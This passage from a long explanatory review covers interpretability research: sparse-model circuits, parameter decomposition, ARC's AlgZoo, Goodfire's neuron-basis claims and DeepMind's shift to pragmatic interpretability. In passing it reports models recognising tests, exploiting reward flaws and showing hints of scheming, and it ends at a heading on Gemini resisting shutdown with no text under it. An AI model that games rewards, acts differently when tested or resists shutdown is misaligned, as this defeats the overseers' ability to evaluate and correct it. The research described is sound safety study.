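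Each model starts dense. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction of weights kept shrinks over roughly the first half of training. A mild limit on activations also leaves about one in four non-zero. The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

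To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues divided the model into very small pieces. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a read from or write to one number in the residual stream. An edge is one non-zero weight. A pruning algorithm learns an on-off switch for each node by minimising

(loss on the task) + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets the price of a node. Nodes that are off stay fixed at their average value over the model's training data. Wang and colleagues, in their work on indirect objects, had averaged over sentences of the same kind as the task, which leaves in place whatever those sentences have in common. The OpenAI team usually looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.

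Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Matching the models' performance matters because a weaker model might have simpler circuits only because it does less. In the reverse test, the team ablated only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. Widening a model without adding non-zero weights made it more capable and its circuits smaller. Training on more text also improved the model's predictions but generally made its circuits larger.

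### How a sparse model closes a quotation

The quotation circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and a second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, which determines where the head attends, and the second as its value, which is what the head copies.

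Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and that the last token always sends out a query of 5. The attention score is the query times the key, so it is 5 at the mark and 0 elsewhere. The head converts scores into shares of attention by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The mark's share is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) = 148.4 / 157.4 = 0.94

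If the type neuron is +1 for a double mark, the head writes 0.94 × 1 = 0.94 into the residual stream, which favours a closing double mark. If it is −1, the head writes −0.94, which favours a closing single mark.

The explanation treats the query as constant, so Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant on all kinds of training text. The model's loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query. They were confident that the model closes strings this way on their task. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. Because there are so few connections, the team hoped that someone could eventually find such a circuit by following the weights, without choosing a task first.

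Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose a nested list has two open brackets among 10 tokens, averaging 0.2, while a flat list of the same length has one, averaging 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the model should close it with one bracket, like a flat list.

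The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists. The team could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment. Long lists even caused the mistake in dense models of similar ability. These examples test a circuit better than the repeated names did for GPT-2 small, because it is much harder to predict from the task alone that a longer list would confuse a model about nesting.

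### How much of a sparse model people can read

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, then interpreted each by hand in about a day. Even so, they had to tidy the bracket circuit by removing parts that seemed redundant and scaling up others to compensate. Their description of it also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 edges between them and the rest of the network. On harder tasks, a concept was often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

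The circuits also fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test from Redwood Research. Fixing an irrelevant node at its average tests only one replacement value. Good results were much harder to get when the replacement could be any value the node takes on ordinary text.

A small circuit for a chosen task also says little about the rest of the model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from single weights instead. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. Then they restored the weight only where the rule held and calculated

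recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss) / (rise in loss with the weight always off)

They also restored the weight only where the rule did not hold. If this recovers more than a little of the loss, the rule has missed places where the weight matters. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the rule holds leaves a rise of 0.0002, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0009, so recovery there is 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75, held at no more than half of all positions, and kept working on text not used to write it.

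| Model | Non-zero MLP weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the weights that affect the loss most had a reliable rule. But most of the surviving weights had none, and a rule specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

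### From sparse models to ordinary ones

A model trained to be sparse may reveal little about the dense models that people use. Switching to sparse models is impractical because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Much of this extra computation is hard to avoid, since modern chips get their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues thought their method was unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. They had also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

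Researchers proposed using "bridges" to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. Before every attention layer and MLP, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that the translations are accurate and a run can begin in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same output as the dense model.

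The team tried this on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model to its value for a single mark, and used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These experiments resemble steering. They show that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark and that the bridge maps to it, but not that the dense model detects and copies the mark by the same steps as the sparse model.

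In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post giving his personal view, Gao acknowledged that building new models makes comparison with earlier circuits harder, but guessed that researchers could extend the method to existing models. One way would be to bridge a sparse model to a large model on only a narrow range of text. His team had suggested focusing on deception or refusal, which would take far fewer resources than covering everything a model does. Another idea was to train a series of readable models and look for recurring patterns that might also appear in dense ones. Gao's more immediate goal was a readable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

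Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models share mechanisms. The same tokens are hard for both to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different starting points, and both make mistakes on long lists. But this evidence comes from behaviour, and very different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs. For example, averaging over a longer text weakens a signal in any model that averages, even if the rest of the circuit is different.

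Results from 2026 did not remove the limit on size. The sparse story model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested had a sparse core and a dense output layer. This design lost less capability than making everything sparse, but it was still a small model of simple stories. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reported that larger versions of the company's interpretable models separated human concepts more cleanly, contrary to the expectation that larger models are always harder to interpret. However, Guide Labs builds its models differently and has a commercial interest in the result, and separating concepts more cleanly does not amount to finding complete circuits.

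### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition avoids the objection about tidy models by starting from an existing trained model. It splits the model's weights into parts, rather than its activations as an SAE does. The parts must add up to the original weights, and each input should require as few of them as possible.

Suppose a small layer has the weight matrix on the left below, and its inputs always point along (1, 1) or (1, −1):

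(3 1 ; 1 3) = (2 2 ; 2 2) + (1 −1 ; −1 1)

Suppose a layer's weight matrix is [3 1; 1 3], with a semicolon separating the rows. It can be split into two parts, [2 2; 2 2] and [1 −1; −1 1], that add up to the original. The input (1, 1) gives (4, 4), all of it from the first part. The input (1, −1) gives (2, −2), all of it from the second. A researcher who read the original matrix one column at a time would need both columns to explain either output and would miss that the layer does two separate jobs.

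Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), looks for such parts by training. For each input, it uses slopes to estimate how much each part affects the output, keeps only the parts with the largest effects, and adjusts them until they reproduce the network's output by themselves. It also penalises parts that are more complicated than necessary, as measured by the rank of their matrices, which is the number of independent directions a matrix can read. Each of the two parts in the example has rank one, since it reads one direction and writes one direction.

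The original method required a lot of compute because every part was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method that was easier to scale and less sensitive to its settings. The method splits the network's weights into rank-one subcomponents and trains a second network to predict how important each one is on each input. It tests these predictions by scaling down the supposedly unimportant subcomponents by random amounts.

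Researchers tested these methods on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the methods can recover mechanisms that don't line up with single neurons, heads or layers, that work on features in superposition, or that need several dimensions. In one study, researchers also recovered induction heads from a small transformer trained on an artificial repetition task.

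### Decomposing a whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on a broad collection of text. They split 28 million of those parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Their method gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token, and multiplies the subcomponent by some m between g and 1. An essential piece, with g = 1, therefore stays whole, while a piece with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

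- the change in the output when an adversary chooses every m to do the most damage
- the change in the output when every m is random
- the total importance of all the pieces
- an extra penalty on pieces that are important too often
- the size of whatever the pieces leave out of the original weights

The adversary is the main innovation. A decomposition could have a separate piece for every passage in the training data, each giving the right output on its passage and counting as important nowhere else. With all the other pieces off, this decomposition would look perfect, although it would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. The adversary would expose it by turning some of the other pieces back on, which would ruin the output.

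The last term in the list corresponds to the error nodes in Anthropic's attribution graphs, but here the training treats the remainder as unimportant by definition, so the network should work without it. The network worked nearly as well with every subcomponent fully on and the remainder removed. Its loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original.

The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, an average of 205 on each token. Keeping only those that the method marked as important raised the loss to about 2.94, a level the original model had reached after roughly 12 per cent of its training. The decomposition is therefore still far from reproducing everything the model learned. It balanced accuracy and simplicity better than transcoders trained in their usual way, but the advantage disappeared when the team trained and scored both methods on the same objectives. It did avoid a common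 fault of transcoders, which tend to split one latent into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. With between half and four times the usual capacity, the method used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents.

The most useful advance may be in explaining attention, which Anthropic's graphs had held fixed. Most language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. In this model several heads did so to some extent, and two subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, explained the behaviour across all of them. Removing the interaction between these subcomponents eliminated the attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it. The subcomponents are smaller than a head but spread over several, which may be one reason circuits made of whole heads have seemed so untidy.

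### Fourteen parts or 158

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits for single prompts. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. With everything outside the circuit switched off, 14 subcomponents were enough to give the right answer. Those 14 failed completely when an adversary could partly restore what had been switched off, and a circuit that could withstand the adversary needed 158 subcomponents.

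The result was similar for "The princess lost her crown". Six subcomponents were enough to predict "her", but the fuller circuit had 150. The researchers explained that the six produce the answer but do not suppress other pathways that would produce different answers. The team said in the LessWrong post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this cast some doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, which use no adversary.

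The same doubt applies to OpenAI's 12-node circuit, since its pruning also replaces everything else with fixed values. But the Goodfire team didn't test that circuit, and experiments on the complete model also support the quotation and bracket circuits. The adversarial test has a weakness too, because its result depends on how strong the adversary is. After 20 rounds of optimisation, the KL divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means no difference. After 320 rounds it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't think perfect robustness was desirable, since a strong enough adversary can combine harmless noise from idle parts into a large effect. They had no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, so it is unclear how large a complete circuit should be.

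A list of 158 parts is not an explanation either. The researchers could describe most of the parts they examined, many of which respond to particular kinds of bracket. But their graph shows only how strongly one part influences another, not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The researchers hoped to automate more of the interpretation.

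They also edited the model by finding a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons and changing its output, so that the model tended to finish every emoticon as a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the team acknowledged having picked a favourable case. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon project on the same model, fine-tuning improved when the author restricted it to one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German.

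The post described the method as more or less ready for models that people care about, which is optimistic given that the results came from a model about half the size of GPT-2 small. Decomposing a whole language model is real progress, since earlier decompositions had covered toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 small, but the researchers expected new faults to appear as they scaled up.

### AlgZoo

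Even very small models can be hard to explain fully, so scale is not the only obstacle. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, released *AlgZoo*, a set of models that it challenged researchers to explain completely. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

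ARC studied models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the numbers one at a time and update a few neurons h after each number x:

new h = max(0, A × h + b × x)

A and b are learned weights, and another matrix turns the final h into a score for each position. ARC counts an explanation as good if it lets someone calculate the model's accuracy from the weights, without running the model on examples. With the same amount of computation, this calculation should also be at least as accurate as an estimate from testing the model on random lists.

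The model for lists of two numbers has 10 parameters, and ARC could explain it completely. With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The difference between the model's two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair (x₀, x₁) falls in. If the coefficients were equal everywhere, the model would always be right. In four regions they differ, but in a direction that never causes a mistake. In the other two they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. Mistakes can therefore occur only in a thin sliver between the model's dividing line and the correct one, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

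To decide whether this explanation amounted to full understanding, ARC counted the coincidences it relies on, in bits. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights took 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in the four safe regions took 4, and the two near-equalities took 11 each, for a total of 40. ARC calls a model fully understood if this total does not exceed the bits of selection that training needed to find it, and it thought 40 was plausibly low enough. Checking every region does not work for deeper models, because the number of regions grows exponentially.

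The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others track the largest with a different number excluded. The researchers extended this idea to build a model by hand that was right 99 per cent of the time, but it needed 22 neurons, so the trained model must do at least part of the job differently. Most of the trained model's other 11 neurons were too densely connected to analyse in the same way. In the online discussion of *AlgZoo*, one reader found a simple formula that closely matched the activity of four neurons, and another found that almost every ablation badly hurt accuracy. Neither had turned their finding into the estimate ARC wanted.

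By ARC's standard, neither the quotation circuit nor the 158-part bracket circuit is a full explanation, because the researchers judged both by running the model on examples. That standard may be stricter than safety work needs. Very small models are also probably unusually hard to explain for their size, since training has to fit everything into a few neurons, and OpenAI's sparse models became easier to interpret when they were larger. ARC argued that large language models can easily do the same tasks, so anyone who hopes to explain a large model completely should practically have to explain these small models first. A large model might use a simpler method that takes up more space, though this is a guess. Even so, it is much easier to find out what a complete explanation requires by studying the 432-parameter model. ARC regards its own analysis by hand as a warm-up. It is now looking for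 algorithms that can produce such estimates automatically, and describes that work as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

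## Goodfire's return to individual neurons

In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. Nine months earlier, ARC had reported that it could not fully explain a model with 432 parameters. The two claims are compatible because they use different standards. ARC wanted to calculate a model's accuracy from its weights, while Cammarata mainly counted neurons whose activity a person can describe. He argues that researchers stopped reading networks directly and turned to SAEs and similar tools because they misread a few early examples, which he had helped find with Chris Olah.

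### Two early examples reread

The examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. To find out what a neuron detects, researchers generated images and adjusted them until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. One neuron, 4e:55, seemed to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition predicts such unrelated pairs when a network has more concepts than neurons.

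Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reports in *推翻一切！* (2026) that it also responds to flames, the pointed faces of foxes and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat, while round objects reduce its activity. The fireboat is good evidence because a neuron for cats and cars would have no obvious reason to respond to one. The older images probably misled people because the training set has so many cats and dogs. The synthesis added whiskers and fur whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's version keeps the synthetic image closer to the activity that real photographs produce.

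The other example is a circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in 2019, in which a car detector appeared to feed into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer uses that combination of neurons. Leiphone reports that his team traced and ablated the circuit and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is facing the camera, which helps the network recognise both cars and dogs. Cammarata never saw another circuit like it and knows of no published example.

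If he is right, the original case for superposition in real networks was weaker than it looked. That doesn't refute the hypothesis, which also has support from toy models.

### Retraining InceptionV1

Researchers had been able to interpret almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames weak tools and the architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with changes that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He counts 99 to 100 per cent of the new version's last-layer neurons as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small model, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while a larger model has separate neurons for specific kinds.

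This shows that a network of that size, trained on those images, need not be hard to read. It is weaker evidence about existing networks. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were messy again.

Leiphone describes a harsher test on an earlier layer, 3b, where signals cannot bypass the neurons. Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, and they covered a wider range of features. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If crowding makes a network combine unrelated concepts, this layer should have been full of arbitrary mixtures instead.

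The test is less decisive than it sounds, because superposition theory doesn't predict arbitrary mixtures in every crowded layer. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, features shared dimensions only when they were rare. Curves and circles occur in many photographs, so a layer that detects them is a poor place to look for superposition. A similar test on a layer that stores rare facts would be more informative.

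### How a neuron's job spreads

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends what it detects step by step during training. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. Cammarata and colleagues first suggested the idea in a 2021 paper, before he had watched neurons develop over training. He has since followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret in the original InceptionV1 architecture, and reports that they too came to detect related things.

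Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about the concepts that share a neuron. If superposition is right, these concepts should have little to do with one another, because the network could have combined its concepts in many almost equally good ways. If recursive generalization is right, a chain of related concepts should connect them, and the intermediate concepts should appear during training in the order of the chain. This order matters because people can invent a chain between almost any two ideas afterwards. A good control would mix random pairs of concepts with real ones and test whether researchers can tell which pairs share a neuron.

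Even if superposition is the wrong explanation, concepts may not line up with single neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that has room for every feature but stores them along directions that each involve several neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features even though the network had enough room. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports evidence of distributed representations in AlexNet, another early image classifier. Explanations based on its neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than explanations based on its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Cammarata might reply that AlexNet is an old design too, but the result is a reason to test each architecture separately.

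### What the 90 per cent figure counts

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It counts poles rather than whole neurons. In Qwen and many other recent models, each neuron takes two weighted sums of its input, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function named SiLU:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

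SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero. If the gate is 3, SiLU turns it into 2.86, and an up value of 2 makes the activation 2.86 × 2 = 5.7. If the up value is −2, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. The positive and negative activations are the neuron's two poles, and they can serve different functions.

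Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent overstates how much has changed, because the two projects studied different models and used different measures. Counting poles instead of whole neurons also raises the 90 per cent figure, since a neuron with one function when positive and another when negative counts as two single-function poles.

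The result depends heavily on the cutoff below which the auditor ignores activations. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its highest activation is 10, that everything above 5 concerns the *Titanic*, and that activations between 2 and 5 mostly concern steam engines. An auditor would find one job with a cutoff at half the maximum, but two with a cutoff at a fifth, or one broad job if steamships and steam engines count as the same thing. Setting the cutoff by percentile would change it again.

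In a footnote, Cammarata says he included a figure mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he warns against treating it as precise. His tools can also make related activity look unrelated. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activity came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. When he examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97 per cent of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

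### Studying neurons with agents

Cammarata wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits first, without training a decomposition such as an SAE. Large numbers of AI agents would trace how neurons connect, propose explanations and run experiments to test them. He thinks an SAE adds a second model that can introduce its own faults. Leiphone reports that he found SAE latents responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

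Other researchers had already begun returning to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do, and they built a method for tracing circuits made of neurons. Their finding counts against one of the main arguments for SAEs, that circuits made of neurons need far more parts.

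On 10 November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When they kept only the most active 7.8 per cent of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

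Goodfire's researchers then sorted each neuron's strong activations into modes, by which earlier neurons caused the activation and how later ones used it. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron was mostly about Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. The paper acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions. In one test, a language model that read a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom mentions any US state. A description that said "US states" might therefore pass for the Colorado neuron, and only passages about states such as Utah or Kansas would expose the mistake. In a harder test, a language model used the description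 to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was ablated, the simulation repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a simulation could at best repair. The team could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

### Outside tests

The sparsity result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many on each token.

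| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire had also left untouched the one expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sent similar tokens to the same expert. inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in Goodfire's model or finished a separate test of the 90 per cent claim.

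Some support came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, where Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, since the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less, though it could still add one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another.

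Even if individual MLP neurons are interpretable, the rest of a transformer may not be. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees that these neurons probably don't use superposition, because the interference would be too great. She expects something like it in the residual stream, however, which needs much more compression. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, likewise expects researchers to need several tools. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he described MLPs as already fairly tractable but favoured parameter decomposition for attention and another method for the residual stream.

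### From labelled neurons to explained behaviour

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay, and a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history", according to *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026). *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, published by The Information, reported that OpenAI had also held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The talks show commercial interest but are not evidence for the hypothesis.

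*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports less enthusiastic responses from other interpretability researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression.

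Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right. A label describes when a neuron is active, but to explain an answer, a researcher also has to know how thousands of neurons combine, through attention heads and later layers, to produce it. Nikankin and colleagues labelled most of the important arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B, yet the labels only weakly explained the model's mistakes. Goodfire's modes go further than labels because they take account of a neuron's neighbours. But recovering 73 per cent of one neuron's effect doesn't show what would happen if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, and in Anthropic's replacement models small errors compounded from layer to layer. Cammarata acknowledged that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

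Facts are a useful case because the DeepMind team had failed to explain how Pythia recalls an athlete's sport. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that most of those neurons represented related concepts. The lookup table may therefore be more readable than the DeepMind team thought. But even if we knew which neurons concern basketball, we still wouldn't know how the model combines "Michael" with "Jordan" to activate them.

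testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked whether Goodfire's results serve the original purpose of the field, which was partly to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. A description written from ordinary text may fail on the strange inputs that produce such behaviour, just as Anthropic's transcoder failed on the scrambled request for password-stealing software.

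Neuron descriptions can be useful for safety work even without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without labelled examples, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer models worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

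## The dispute over pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Shone and Dunlap judged their neuron descriptions partly by how useful they were for tasks such as detecting harmful text. ARC wants an explanation from which someone could calculate a model's accuracy. This difference in standards became an open dispute in December 2025. On 1 December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, and it urged other researchers to do the same. Under its new approach, which it called pragmatic interpretability, researchers work on problems that matter for safety, use whatever method is simplest, and judge the work by measurable results. Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal, which he called ambitious interpretability, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

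### Why DeepMind changed its goal

The DeepMind team mainly aims to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, turns out well. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and it particularly values work that would help if AGI came in two to five. Near-complete reverse-engineering still looked far off, while partial understanding had already helped researchers investigate real models. The team concluded that one more interpretability researcher would probably do more good working on a concrete safety problem than pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering.

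Some of the team's reasons for doubting the old goal concern messy mechanisms. Superposition may spread features across layers as well as neurons. Self-repair means that ablation doesn't give clean information. SAEs and similar tools leave a large error, and the team saw no sign that anyone was eliminating it. Larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones leave in the error, so the team doubted that the error was merely interference between overlapping features. It pictured a network as having some legible structure, which drives the main aspects of its behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly obscure heuristics that also affect performance. Interpretability had succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the heuristics.

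The team's other reasons had little to do with the messiness of models. By 2025 models recognised tests, exploited flaws in their rewards and showed hints of scheming, so researchers could study such behaviour directly instead of speculating about it. Researchers had also become better at training model organisms. Existing techniques struggled with models that reason at length, use tools and act over many turns, and models designed to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with ordinary ones. The team was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It now thought the strongest argument for the new approach was that it seemed to have more impact.

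The messiness therefore contributed to the change but doesn't fully explain it. The team described its picture of legible structure and messy heuristics in a footnote and said the pivot did not depend on it. A tidier network would have made reverse-engineering more attractive, but a method that needed twenty years would still have been too slow for a team planning for AGI in five. Nanda, the team's leader, had raised both concerns in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. By Wiblin's account, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was probably dead because the technical and practical barriers were too great to overcome before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level AI.

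### Proxy tasks and two-week deadlines

A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal about future models. Google DeepMind's team calls this goal a North Star. For example, the goal might be to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, and the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Anthropic did in its audit. A proxy is good if success on it would make a researcher believe they were closer to the goal.

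Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang started from such a task in a project the team supervised. Fine-tuning data sometimes contain a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints to a capable model that it is in training. As a proxy for this problem, they used data in which every example had a misleading cue, and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. Several methods failed, but ablating the parts of the model's activations that represented the unwanted concepts worked, and could also prevent emergent misalignment.

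The team had concluded from its work on SAEs that it needed such tasks. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether SAEs could describe any activation in an interpretable way. New designs reduced the reconstruction error, but nobody knew what a lower error made possible, or how low it had to be. The team had learned far more from comparing SAEs with simple probes.

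Researchers may also start from curiosity and look for a task later. The team recommends that they set a time limit in advance, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a prediction that would test what they have found. If they can't find one, the team advises them to move on or extend the deadline once at most. The team's own attempt to explain how Pythia recalls athletes' sports lasted six or seven months. Under this rule, they would have reviewed it within weeks.

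Validation can be simple. While studying hallucinations with SAEs, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando noticed latents that seemed to indicate whether the model had information about a person or thing. Steering with these latents made the model produce made-up answers to questions it would normally have refused, or refuse to answer simple factual questions. The test was convincing partly because they had found the latents without looking for anything related to refusal.

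The team's other rule is to try the simplest methods first, including prompting, linear probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when these fail. The team does not object to complicated methods that have been shown to work.

### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

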